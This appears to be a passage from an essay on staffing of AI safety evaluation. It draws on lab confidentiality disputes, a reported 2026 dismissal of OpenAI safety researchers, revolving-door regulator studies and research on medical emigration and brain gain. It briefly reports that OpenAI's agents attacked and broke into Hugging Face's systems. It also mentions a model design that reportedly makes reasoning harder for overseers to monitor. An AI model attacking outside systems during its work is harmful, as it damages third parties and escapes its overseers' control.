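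Confidentiality terms can bind staff even after they leave a lab. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. That year OpenAI also faced criticism for asking departing staff to promise not to disparage it. It then said it would not take shares from anyone who refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI without signing, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

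Lab staff sometimes speak in public, and in large numbers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter, signed by 1,224 frontier lab employees and endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that calls for the ability to control the pace of AI development. But signing a general statement alongside a thousand colleagues is much safer than publishing evidence that your employer's new model is dangerous.

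A company can also weaken internal scrutiny without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this on 18 August and told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

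There is a reasonable case for that arrangement. A central team can write warnings that the engineers never act on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may catch a problem sooner. The slowdown in August also came after the reorganisation, so something inside the company could still delay a model. But no single team now has the whole picture, and it is harder for outsiders to find out who judged a model safe.

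OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times before. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, dissolved when its leader Jan Leike left in May 2024, according to Gizmodo's timeline. In early 2026 the company moved all seven members of its mission alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The columnist discloses that their partner works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. An earlier column, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, described the same pattern at Meta and Google, where employees spoke out and the company then broke up their team and declared its work everyone's responsibility. Some of these changes may have been sensible management, but a lab can't reorganise AISI or the AI Office if it dislikes their findings.

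### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for METR's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had earlier moved to OpenAI from AISI, and his MATS profile, which lists him as an OpenAI employee, is out of date.

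OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust", and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said that it has not fired and does not fire employees for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but it did not publish the details.

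The researchers gave their side on 8 October, in a four-page letter and in posts on X. Each had heard a different reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang said that the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished the job.
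- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter maintains that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Later reporting added detail to OpenAI's case. On 1 September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Later that month, its security staff questioned the researchers and asked for access to their private phones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*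 (2026), which retells a second Wall Street Journal report. The company suspected them of passing details of internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, over the messaging app Signal.

Some of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had set their Signal chats to delete automatically. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers deny leaking to The Information or breaking any rules.

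Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages on an unapproved app would worry any security team. Using such messages also leaves the researchers without a record that could clear them. But the company has not said what information they allegedly mishandled, and Korbak's account is specific enough that OpenAI could contradict it if it were false.

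Both accounts give the fourth premise some support. If the researchers are right, OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher for the way he helped an outside evaluator. If OpenAI is right, staff still have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, because the company hasn't said publicly what the three did wrong. A cautious employee would then tell METR less. The letter warns of this effect inside OpenAI, and its signatories also fear that the company will use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. OpenAI answered that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks.

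OpenAI had faced disputes over dismissals before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Colleagues, like outsiders, can't easily tell ordinary discipline from retaliation, so even a justified dismissal can make them more careful about what they say.

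Lab staff can therefore replace outside evaluators fairly well at finding and fixing faults, and much less well at telling the public about them.

### People who have left, and people who oversee from within

Former staff can criticise a lab without risking dismissal. OpenAI's former safety lead called for releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), and Joe Benton criticised the labs openly after leaving Anthropic for METR. But people who leave may still hold shares in the company and be bound by confidentiality, and their knowledge of its models soon goes out of date. Some join a competitor. Leike, who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. His criticism may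 still be right, but an employee of a rival has reasons to be harsh.

Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 is a different case, because it brought a government evaluator into a lab's own oversight. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models at the US government's testing centre. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and he also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

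The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to ask OpenAI when the committee learned of the agents' break-ins, what part it had in the work with independent auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. These are sensible questions to ask about any internal overseer. Christiano has the expertise to question OpenAI's managers closely, and they can't dismiss him as they could an employee. But the foundation owns a large stake in the company, and nothing obliges the committee to make its findings public.

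The government has also lost some of Christiano's work. He remains a senior technical adviser at the testing centre but has stepped back from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It makes sense that he doesn't evaluate other labs' models either, since someone who helps govern OpenAI shouldn't be grading a competitor such as Anthropic.

### What revolving doors did elsewhere

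Nothing suggests that the prospect of a seat at OpenAI influenced Christiano's work in government. But the worry that job prospects bias supervisors is an old one, and economists have tested it in other professions. Under the capture hypothesis, supervisors go easy on a company because they hope it will hire them. Under the skill-display hypothesis, supervisors who hope for a better job work harder and find more faults, because employers pay for people who are good at finding them.

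*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found evidence of capture among credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The study followed analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated, and compared their ratings of that company with other agencies' ratings of it, both before and during the run-up to the move. The analysts rated their future employers too generously before leaving but did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the result.

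*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a similar pattern in US patent office records. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were later cited less often, a sign of lower quality.

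Evidence on US securities lawyers mostly suggests the opposite. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who went on to private law firms were generally tougher, although some smaller groups showed signs of leniency. The main result could partly reflect talent, since a gifted lawyer may win more and get better job offers.

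Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, addressed that problem more directly. She linked the careers of analysts who rated securitised debt (bundles of loans, such as mortgages, that banks sell to investors) to the accuracy of their ratings. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Analysts also rated more accurately when their chances of a job at an investment bank rose, which talent alone would not explain.

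### Why the results differ

The Kempf and Cornaggia studies measured different things about rating analysts. An analyst can rate most debt more accurately in the hope of a better job and still favour the one company that is about to make an offer. In the other studies, it matters who does the hiring and who can see good work.

| Who judges | Future employer | Can other employers see good work? | Main result |
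|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts rating companies | The company they rate | Partly | Lenient to that company |
| Patent examiners | Firms whose applications they decide | Hardly, as each decision is one of thousands | Lenient |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that may defend the accused | Yes, from court cases | Mostly tougher |
| Analysts rating securitised debt | Banks that sell such debt | Yes, once the debt does well or badly | More accurate |

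A law firm loses little when a prosecutor who later becomes a partner there wins a case against another firm's client. It may even gain, because fear of tough prosecutors brings it business. A company whose credit rating falls, however, has to pay more to borrow.

A rough formula combines the two effects. Suppose n companies might hire a tester, including the one under test. A tough finding makes each of the others more likely to offer a job by g, if it sees the finding, which happens with probability v. It makes the tested company less likely to offer one by c. The expected number of job offers then changes by:

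v(n − 1)g − c

In an invented example, a tester reports a flaw at one of five companies. Each rival that sees the finding becomes 2 percentage points more likely to offer the tester a job, and the company tested becomes 6 points less likely to. If all four rivals see the finding, the tester can expect 0.02 more job offers. If each rival has only an even chance of seeing it, the tester can expect 0.02 fewer. With twenty companies and the same even chance, the tester can expect 0.13 more. The example shows why a field with few employers and many secrets is more prone to capture.

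A handful of labs pay AI evaluators far more than anyone else does, the company under test is often one of an evaluator's most likely future employers, and redactions hide some of the evaluator's best work from that company's rivals. Rating agency analysts who went to work for companies they had rated were in a similar position. Group decisions offer some protection, but rating agencies also decide by committee, and their analysts still favoured future employers.

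Other features favour rigour. A lab hires testers to find weaknesses, so someone who breaks its safeguards has shown the skill it wants, and c may be zero or even negative. The result is also easy to check, because an attack on a safeguard either works or doesn't. Capture is more likely where a tester must use judgement, for example in deciding whether a company's risk report is adequate or how strongly to word a warning. AISI partly limits this freedom by drafting its main claims before it receives a model. The finding a lab would prefer is also not always obvious, since a high score for dangerous ability may delay a release but also advertises how capable the model is.

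Evaluation can weaken when testers leave, even if they never favoured anyone. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) modelled how people of differing skill choose between working for a bank or a regulator. Some accept lower pay as regulators because they value the work or learn from it. In the model, bankers are more skilled on average than regulators, and their pay depends more on performance. During a boom, banks draw the best people away from regulation, and misconduct increases. In an extended version, young regulators build their skills and the best of them switch to banking in mid-career.

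Supervision can suffer even if none of those regulators is corrupt. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found a similar pattern in the CVs of US banking regulators, more of whom left for private employers during booms. AI labs are in a boom now, so the model gives a reason to expect evaluators to lose their best mid-career staff, even if those staff judge the labs fairly until they leave.

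The Cornaggia study's method would also work for AI. When two evaluators judge the same risk report, researchers could check whether people who later joined the company had judged it more leniently than the other evaluator. Too few people have made such moves so far for a reliable answer, but evaluators could start recording who drafted each judgement and where those people worked next.

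## What the emigration of doctors and nurses did to the countries they left

Only a handful of testers are known to have moved between evaluators and labs, which is too few to show what harm their departures did. Poorer countries have lost hundreds of thousands of doctors and nurses to richer ones, and economists have long argued about how much harm this caused.

### How many work abroad

In 2023, 606,000 doctors and 732,000 nurses in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, had trained outside the country where they worked. Lauren, Ramalho and colleagues give these figures in a joint chapter by the OECD and the World Health Organization (WHO). The totals had grown by 62% and 71% since 2010. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany employed about three-fifths of each group.

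Rich countries already relied on foreign doctors in 2005, when Fitzhugh Mullan found that between 23% and 28% of doctors in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia had trained abroad. Lower-income countries had trained between 40% and 75% of these doctors, according to a summary in *Post-graduation migration intentions of students of Lebanese medical schools*. *Physician Emigration from Sub-Saharan Africa to the United States* reports that Mullan's total included 13,272 doctors from medical schools in sub-Saharan Africa.

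The countries that send the most people are often not the ones that lose the largest share. Researchers usually measure that share with an emigration rate:

emigration rate = doctors abroad / (doctors abroad + doctors at home)

India had almost 99,000 doctors working in OECD countries in 2020/21, more than any other country, but its emigration rate was below 10%. Jamaica's was 58% for doctors and 90% for nurses. Sierra Leone and Haiti each had more than 80% of their nurses abroad. Lauren and colleagues advise caution with the exact rates because countries count their health workers at home differently.

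The WHO lists 55 countries as having the most pressing shortages of health workers. They have 21% of the world's people but only 5% of its doctors, nurses and midwives. Even so, about 89,000 doctors and 257,000 nurses born in these countries were working in OECD countries.

A country's emigration rate for doctors can fall even as more of them leave, if it trains enough new ones. Adovor, Czaika and colleagues (2021) found in *Medical brain drain* that the rates for sub-Saharan Africa were stable or falling between 1990 and 2014, although more of the region's doctors were moving to Western Europe. Trends differed widely between countries. Since 2000, the rate has fallen by 41 percentage points in Tanzania and risen by 35 in Cameroon.

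### Country of birth and country of training

The best-known count for Africa comes from Clemens and Pettersson (2008), in *New data on African health professionals abroad*. They asked the census offices of nine destination countries for figures and counted about 65,000 African-born doctors and 70,000 African-born nurses living there around 2000. That was roughly a fifth of all African-born doctors and a tenth of all African-born nurses. The share of doctors abroad ranged from 5% for Egypt to 75% for Mozambique.

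Mozambique's medical association estimated that only about 5% of Mozambican doctors worked abroad. Census figures were higher mostly because they included doctors of European descent who were born in Mozambique and left around independence in 1975. The association presumably did not count these doctors as Mozambican.

Many other doctors also change category with the definition:

| Doctor | Whose loss, by country of birth | Whose loss, by country of training |
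|---|---|---|
| Born and trained in Ghana, works in the UK | Ghana's | Ghana's |
| Born in Zambia, trained in South Africa, works in the UK | Zambia's | South Africa's |
| Left Nigeria aged five, trained and works in the US | Nigeria's | Nobody's |
| Born in France, trained in Romania, works in France | Nobody's | Romania's |

Country of training better measures what governments spent on people who then left. However, it would show no loss of doctors from the 12 African countries that had no internationally accredited medical school. It also misses most African nurses in France, because French law made them train again there. Country of birth includes these people, but also many who left as children and might never have become doctors at home.

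Counting doctors by country of birth rather than country of training also changes the totals. Clemens and Pettersson's figures give about 26,300 doctors born in sub-Saharan Africa in the four countries that Mullan studied. That is twice Mullan's count of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa, which used data from about four years later. In Norway, more than half of the "foreign-trained" doctors are Norwegians who studied abroad.

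### Estimates of what the countries lost

A count of doctors and nurses abroad does not measure harm to the countries they left, though journalists have treated it as if it did. When Clemens and Pettersson's figures came out, the BBC reported that Africa was "being drained of doctors", and its French-language service implied that emigration was killing Africans. In a post quoted by the development economist Blattman, Clemens objected that the study had only counted where people worked.

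Some researchers have tried to put a price on the loss. In 2011, Mills, Kanters and colleagues, in *The financial cost of doctors emigrating from sub-Saharan Africa*, added up what nine governments had spent on the schooling and medical training of doctors who later left. The cost per doctor ranged from about $21,000 in Uganda to $58,700 in South Africa. They then added the interest that each government could have earned on the money:

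lost return = cost of education × (1 + r)^t

Here r is the interest rate on a savings deposit and t is the number of years between the doctor's emigration and retirement. The total came to $2.17 billion, about two-thirds of it from South Africa. The four destination countries saved an estimated $4.55 billion by not training these doctors themselves.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate (r) and the number of years (t). The total falls to $1.41 billion with shorter periods and lower training costs, and rises to $13.53 billion with each country's own deposit rate and a full career abroad. *The financial losses from the migration of nurses from Malawi* (Muula, Panulo and Maseko, 2006) applied the same kind of formula to a nurse whose education had cost $9,330. Over 30 years, the loss was about $71,000 at 7% interest and $7.5 million at 25%. A bank rate of 25% probably reflects high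 inflation in the local currency, so applying it to a sum in dollars greatly exaggerates the loss.

Even with a sensible interest rate, the formula measures what a government could have earned by banking the money, which is a poor guide to how many patients went untreated. Mills and colleagues also leave out doctors who return and money that doctors send home. They cite a survey in which African doctors in North America sent home about $4,500 a year. Over 30 years that would be $135,000, more than twice the cost of training a doctor in South Africa. But the money sent home goes mostly to relatives, while the government paid for the training.

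In *The impact of physician migration on mortality in low and middle-income countries*, Saluja, Rudolfson and colleagues (2020) estimated the monetary cost of deaths that emigrating doctors would have prevented. They assumed that each extra doctor prevents a certain number of deaths, and multiplied the deaths that emigrants would have prevented by the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $20 to cut their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $200,000 to prevent one death. Saluja and colleagues put the loss to low- and middle-income countries at $15.86 billion a year, with a 95% range from $3.4 billion to $38.2 billion.

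Saluja and colleagues' total is right only if a doctor who stayed would have saved as many lives as they assume. That assumption has some support. *Global Brain Drain* cites a 2017 analysis of 208 countries in which mothers and young children died less often where there were more doctors. But countries with more doctors also tend to have cleaner water, better roads and richer families, and it is hard to separate the effects.

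### Tests of the effect on health

Researchers can also check directly whether health is worse in countries that lost more staff. Clemens (2007) did this for all 53 African countries in *Do visas kill?*. Countries with more doctors abroad relative to their population also had more doctors at home, and fewer of their children died before the age of five. Few doctors had left Niger and more than half had left Ghana, but children were no healthier in Niger than in Ghana.

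These comparisons don't prove that emigration is harmless, because a country with good medical schools may be able to staff its own hospitals and still send doctors abroad. Clemens therefore looked for factors that affect how many people leave but have no direct effect on health, and chose colonial language and country size. A doctor trained in English could apply for any of about 860,000 jobs in the main destination countries, compared with 210,000 for one trained in French. Health workers from small countries also leave more often. If emigration does harm, countries whose language and size made leaving easier should have fewer health workers and sicker people.

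Clemens found that emigration had no detectable negative effect on the number of doctors or nurses at home, on child mortality, or on ten other measures, including vaccination, treatment for diarrhoea and births attended by trained staff.

This result could be biased because French and British rule left behind different laws and schools, which might affect health in other ways, though Clemens adjusted for income, school enrolment and war. With only 53 countries, the tests could also miss a modest harm, and Clemens accepts that no test can prove an effect to be exactly zero. Counting emigrants by country of birth also includes people who grew up abroad. In one survey of African-born doctors in North America, about 18% had arrived more than six years before they earned their medical degree. Clemens repeated the main tests for doctors with a count based mostly on country of training and got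 the same result.

A country could lose 40% of its doctors without having fewer left if others took their place, and Clemens infers that this happened. Governments may have trained replacements, or the chance to leave may have drawn more people into the profession, as Batista (2025) reports for nurses in the Philippines.

In *HIV Pandemic, Medical Brain Drain, and Economic Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the economists Bhargava and Docquier followed countries from 1990 to 2004. According to Clemens, an early version of the paper linked the emigration of doctors to more adult deaths from AIDS but found no effect on life expectancy. Clemens criticised the data for counting African doctors by birth in some destination countries and by training or citizenship in others. For 10 of the 16 destinations, the researchers had only one or two actual counts and estimated the other years. They also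 did not check whether emigration had reduced the number of doctors at home, the most obvious way it could cause deaths.

Bhargava and Docquier found less cause for concern in a later paper with Moullan, *Modeling the effects of physician emigration on human development* (2011). The paper examined child mortality and vaccination across developing countries and found that emigration had no significant effect on infant and child deaths. It disagreed with Clemens on one point, finding that any extra training was too small to replace the doctors who left. Having more doctors at home was associated with lower child mortality only where more than about 60% of adults could read, perhaps because parents who can read make better use of a doctor's advice.

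More recent evidence also suggests that the number of doctors in a country depends on much more than emigration. Doctors' yearly emigration from shortage countries fell by nearly 30% after the WHO adopted a code on ethical recruitment in 2010. But these countries still fell further behind others in doctors per person, according to *Changes in Physician Emigration and Density After the 2010 WHO Global Code* (Ramesh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026).

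All of these tests concern basic care or the total number of doctors. Emigration could do more damage to specialist services, where a country may have only a few trained people. *International Migration of Doctors, and Its Impact on Availability of Psychiatrists* lists 326 psychiatrists in the Philippines and 1,590 Filipino psychiatrists in the United States. If they had all stayed, the Philippines would have had almost six times as many per person. This probably overstates the loss, because some may have become psychiatrists only after they moved.

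Arrivals from abroad partly offset South Africa's loss of specialists. *South Africa and the Surgical Diaspora* found 1,295 South African surgeons, anaesthesiologists and obstetricians in 14 rich countries, about 16% of the total. But 713 foreign graduates were practising these specialties in South Africa, more than half of them from other low- or middle-income countries, which may have been less able than South Africa to spare the staff.

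### Why so many departures had so little measurable effect

Saluja and colleagues' estimate of billions in losses is easier to reconcile with Clemens's finding of no effect because many of the emigrants would not have been treating the poor if they had stayed. According to Clemens, far more health professionals from South Africa and Kenya worked outside the public sector, or outside health care altogether, than worked abroad. Mills and colleagues cite a 14-fold difference in the number of doctors per person between South African cities and rural areas. Keeping doctors in the country by refusing them visas does not move them to rural clinics.

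Some of those who emigrated would have had no job if they had stayed. The Center for Global Development (2008), the think tank where Clemens worked, described large numbers of unemployed nurses in many countries whose health systems were short of money. Until 2007 the International Monetary Fund also capped what several African governments could spend on health workers' pay, according to *The Code of Practice and its enduring relevance*. Those countries could have had unemployed nurses even while their hospitals were short of staff.

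Employing health workers didn't guarantee that patients received care, either. Clemens cites unannounced visits to 100 government health facilities in Uganda, where 37% of the staff who should have been working were absent. In ten Tanzanian health centres, staff spent 26% of their time on breaks, social contacts, unexplained absences and waiting for patients. Low pay and poor equipment may explain some of this, and they are also reasons to emigrate.

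Highly trained staff were not essential for preventing or treating the most common causes of child death. Children in rural Mozambique died mainly because they lacked rehydration during diarrhoea, protection against malaria and simple treatment for chest infections, all of which less-trained workers can provide.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 doctors leave a country. If they had stayed, 10 would have found no medical work, 60 would have gone into private or city practice, and 30 would have joined public clinics for the poor. If staff at those clinics are present 63% of the time, as in the Ugandan survey, poor patients lose the equivalent of about 19 full-time doctors. An estimate that counts all 100 as full-time doctors in those clinics would make the loss look more than five times as large as it is.

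In Clemens's economic model, the public may lose less from each doctor's emigration in countries where public clinics do the most good for society but pay badly. Few doctors there choose to work in public clinics, so the average emigrant is more likely to leave a private practice than a public clinic.

This explanation has limits. City patients matter too, and a city hospital that loses a doctor may recruit a replacement from a rural one. In a country that has funded posts and stocked its clinics but still can't find staff, the averages understate the harm of each departure. The destination country does not always gain what the source country loses. According to Lauren and colleagues, only 36% of Canada's foreign-born, foreign-trained doctors were working as doctors in 2021, so many of the rest were treating patients in neither country.

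### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

Testing institutes, like health services, depend on scarce specialists and compete with employers that can pay much more. Both also do work that benefits many people who don't pay for it, so the market alone is unlikely to provide enough of it.

Clinics and evaluation institutes can both lack things other than staff. A clinic may have no medicines, and an institute may be waiting for access to a model. In medicine, large losses of staff can have little measurable effect where posts, pay or equipment were already limiting the service. This evidence supports caution about the third premise, that staffing is what limits evaluation.

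In both fields, one employer's hiring can also cause a shortage at another employer. Lauren and colleagues describe a cascade in which France loses doctors to Switzerland but gains them from Italy, which gains them from Greece. If a lab hires from AISI, AISI may fill the post with someone from the EU's AI Office, a move at least two people made in 2025. The AI Office would then be short of staff even though no lab had hired from it.

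But the reassuring results on child mortality may not carry over to AI. A community health worker can treat diarrhoea, whereas few people can build a cyber range or get the best performance out of a new model. In that respect, AI evaluation is more like psychiatry or surgery, where studies of basic health care offer little guidance. Clemens could also compare child deaths across 53 countries, but there are only a few major AI evaluators and no similar count of the dangers they missed.

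A doctor who moves from Accra to London stops treating patients in Ghana. A safety researcher who moves from a public institute to a lab may still protect the people the institute served, because those people use the lab's models or are affected by them. If the researcher fixes a dangerous fault before a model is released, people in Ghana benefit as much as people in Britain.

Evaluators produce information that many countries can use at once, whereas a surgeon working in London can't also operate on patients in Nairobi. A country without an evaluator may therefore lose little as long as someone else tests new models and publishes the results. But many countries then depend on the same few evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has an even chance of missing a particular danger in a model, and their mistakes are independent. Three evaluators will all miss it one time in eight, two will both miss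 it one time in four, and one working alone will miss it half the time. Having fewer evaluators raises the risk for every country that relies on their reports, including those that never employed an evaluator.

Sharing also works only for what evaluators can publish. A foreign government that wanted to see the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report would need its own access.

The largest difference from medical migration is that the lab hiring the tester is also the organisation being evaluated. A British hospital that recruits a Ghanaian nurse doesn't benefit from the weaker service in Ghana. A lab that recruits a tester removes someone who might have found fault with its models, whether or not it intends to. A closer parallel would be a drug company that hires the officials who test its medicines. Studies of medical migration can't measure this kind of harm, because the nurses who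 left weren't responsible for inspecting the hospitals that hired them.

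## When the chance to leave enlarges the pool that stays

Clemens found that emigration caused no detectable loss of doctors in African countries. One possible reason is that the chance of a well-paid job abroad draws more people into a profession, many of whom never emigrate. A country may then end up with more trained people than if nobody could leave, which economists call a brain gain. Many also use the term for the benefits of returning workers and of the money and knowledge emigrants send home, but those benefits arise differently.

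### The brain-gain model

Suppose a nurse earns four times as much abroad as at home, and one trained nurse in five gets to leave. A nursing graduate can expect to earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 times the home salary. This makes nursing school look much more attractive than it would without emigration, yet four out of five graduates will work at home.

Mountford published a formal model of this idea in 1997, as did Stark, Helmenstein and Prskawetz. In simplified form, let p be the share of trained people who leave, and e(p) the share of young people who train when they face that chance of leaving. The country gains if:

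e(p)(1 − p) > e(0)

The country gains trained people only if the share of young people who train and stay exceeds the share who would have trained if nobody could leave. If 5% would train without emigration and 20% of trained people leave, the country gains only if more than 5% / 0.8 = 6.25% train.

Whether that many people train depends on how strongly they respond to the chance to leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that each 10-point rise in the share who leave prompts another 0.625% of young people to train.

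| Share of trained people who leave | Share who must train to break even | Share who do train (imaginary) | Share who train and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 5.56% | 5.63% | 5.06% |
| 20% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 5.00% |
| 50% | 10.00% | 8.13% | 4.06% |
| 80% | 25.00% | 10.00% | 2.00% |

The largest gain is tiny and comes at an exit rate of 10%. It disappears at 20%, and beyond that the losses become large, because the people who leave include some who would have trained anyway.

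The model works only if exit is uncertain, because if everyone who trained could leave and wanted to, no amount of extra training would help the country. The simple formula also treats leavers and stayers as equally able, but foreign employers may choose the best.

### Which countries gain and lose

Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008), in *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries*, tested the idea on 127 countries. Where skilled people had better prospects of emigrating, more people got an education, counting those who later left. The economists then simulated how many educated people each country would have had without skilled emigration. Countries with low levels of education and low emigration rates tended to gain.

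In a working-paper version, Beine, Docquier and Rapoport reported that more countries lost from skilled emigration than gained, and that the losses tended to be larger than the gains. But the largest developing countries all gained, so skilled emigration may have raised the total number of skilled workers living in the developing world.

Docquier's *The brain drain from developing countries*, published by IZA World of Labor, finds that 88 of 108 countries lost from the brain drain and 20 gained. Brazil, China and India gained moderately, while many small, sub-Saharan African and Central American countries lost. On average, the gain in educated people was largest at an exit rate of about 10% and disappeared above roughly 15–20%. The invented numbers in the table reproduce this pattern. IZA World of Labor has since replaced the article with one that is more hopeful about the benefits and says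 the net effect depends on context and on which skills leave.

Comparisons between countries can't show what causes what, because a government that improves its schools may raise both the number of graduates and the number who qualify for jobs abroad. Sudden changes in who could leave provide better evidence.

### Filipino nurses

In 2000 the United States began giving unused work visas to people from countries that had reached their annual limit, including the Philippines. The unused visas ran out in February 2007, and visas for Filipino nurses fell back sharply. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) compared provinces that had long sent many nurses abroad with those that had sent few.

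In response, enrolment in nursing degrees across the Philippines rose from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006, then fell. The number of nursing graduates peaked at 113,484 in 2009, ten times as many as in 2002. In an average high-migration province, the extra visas led to about 32 more departures and 294 more newly licensed nurses a year, or nine new nurses for each one who left. Few other explanations would fit a boom that began when the visas became available and faded after they ran out.

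*Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), reports that nationally, 26,835 nurses left for the United States between 2000 and 2006 and 113,775 qualified, a net increase of 86,940. The net figure overstates the brain gain because some of the new nurses would have qualified without the visas. The comparison between provinces is meant to exclude those nurses.

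Most of the extra students seem to have switched from other subjects, since total university enrolment barely changed. But they were more likely to finish their degrees, and the overall graduation rate rose by about 12%. The country therefore gained graduates as well as nurses, though it may have lost people it needed in other fields.

Many of the new nurses also struggled to find work. Some paid hospitals to let them work as "volunteers", and others took jobs in call centres. Training more people improves a service only if someone pays them to work in it. A government programme hired 20,000 nurses for rural clinics and hospitals. Abarcar and Theoharides found no significant effect on deaths among children and mothers, but those estimates are imprecise.

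### Indian computer workers

The US Congress raised the yearly limit on new H-1B visas, which let companies sponsor graduates, from 65,000 to 115,000 in 1999 and to 195,000 in 2001, then lowered it. *Did U.S. Immigration Policy Influence India's IT Boom?* (Khanna and Morales, 2023) reports that computer scientists earned eight times as much in the United States as in India in 1995. India had few computing jobs at the time.

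The two economists compared Indian university courses that had many former students in America with courses that had few. When the visa limit rose, enrolment and exam passes grew more in the courses with many former students there. Young workers also moved into computing much more readily than older ones, who would have had to give up established careers.

Khanna and Morales, in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, simulated what would have happened without the migration. In their model, migration raised the number of computer workers in India by 42% and the output of India's IT industry by 25% in 2010. When they stopped people in the model from changing occupation, migration cut India's IT output by 10%. So the gain came entirely from people choosing to learn computing. Those people also competed with one another, and migration lowered Indian computer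 workers' wages by 12%.

In 2000 one Indian computer scientist worked in the United States for every two in India, an exit rate of about a third. That is well above Docquier's limit of 15–20%, but the limit is an average for all educated workers, not a threshold for every profession. India already had strong engineering colleges and many English speakers, which helped it respond.

### Fiji after the 1987 coups

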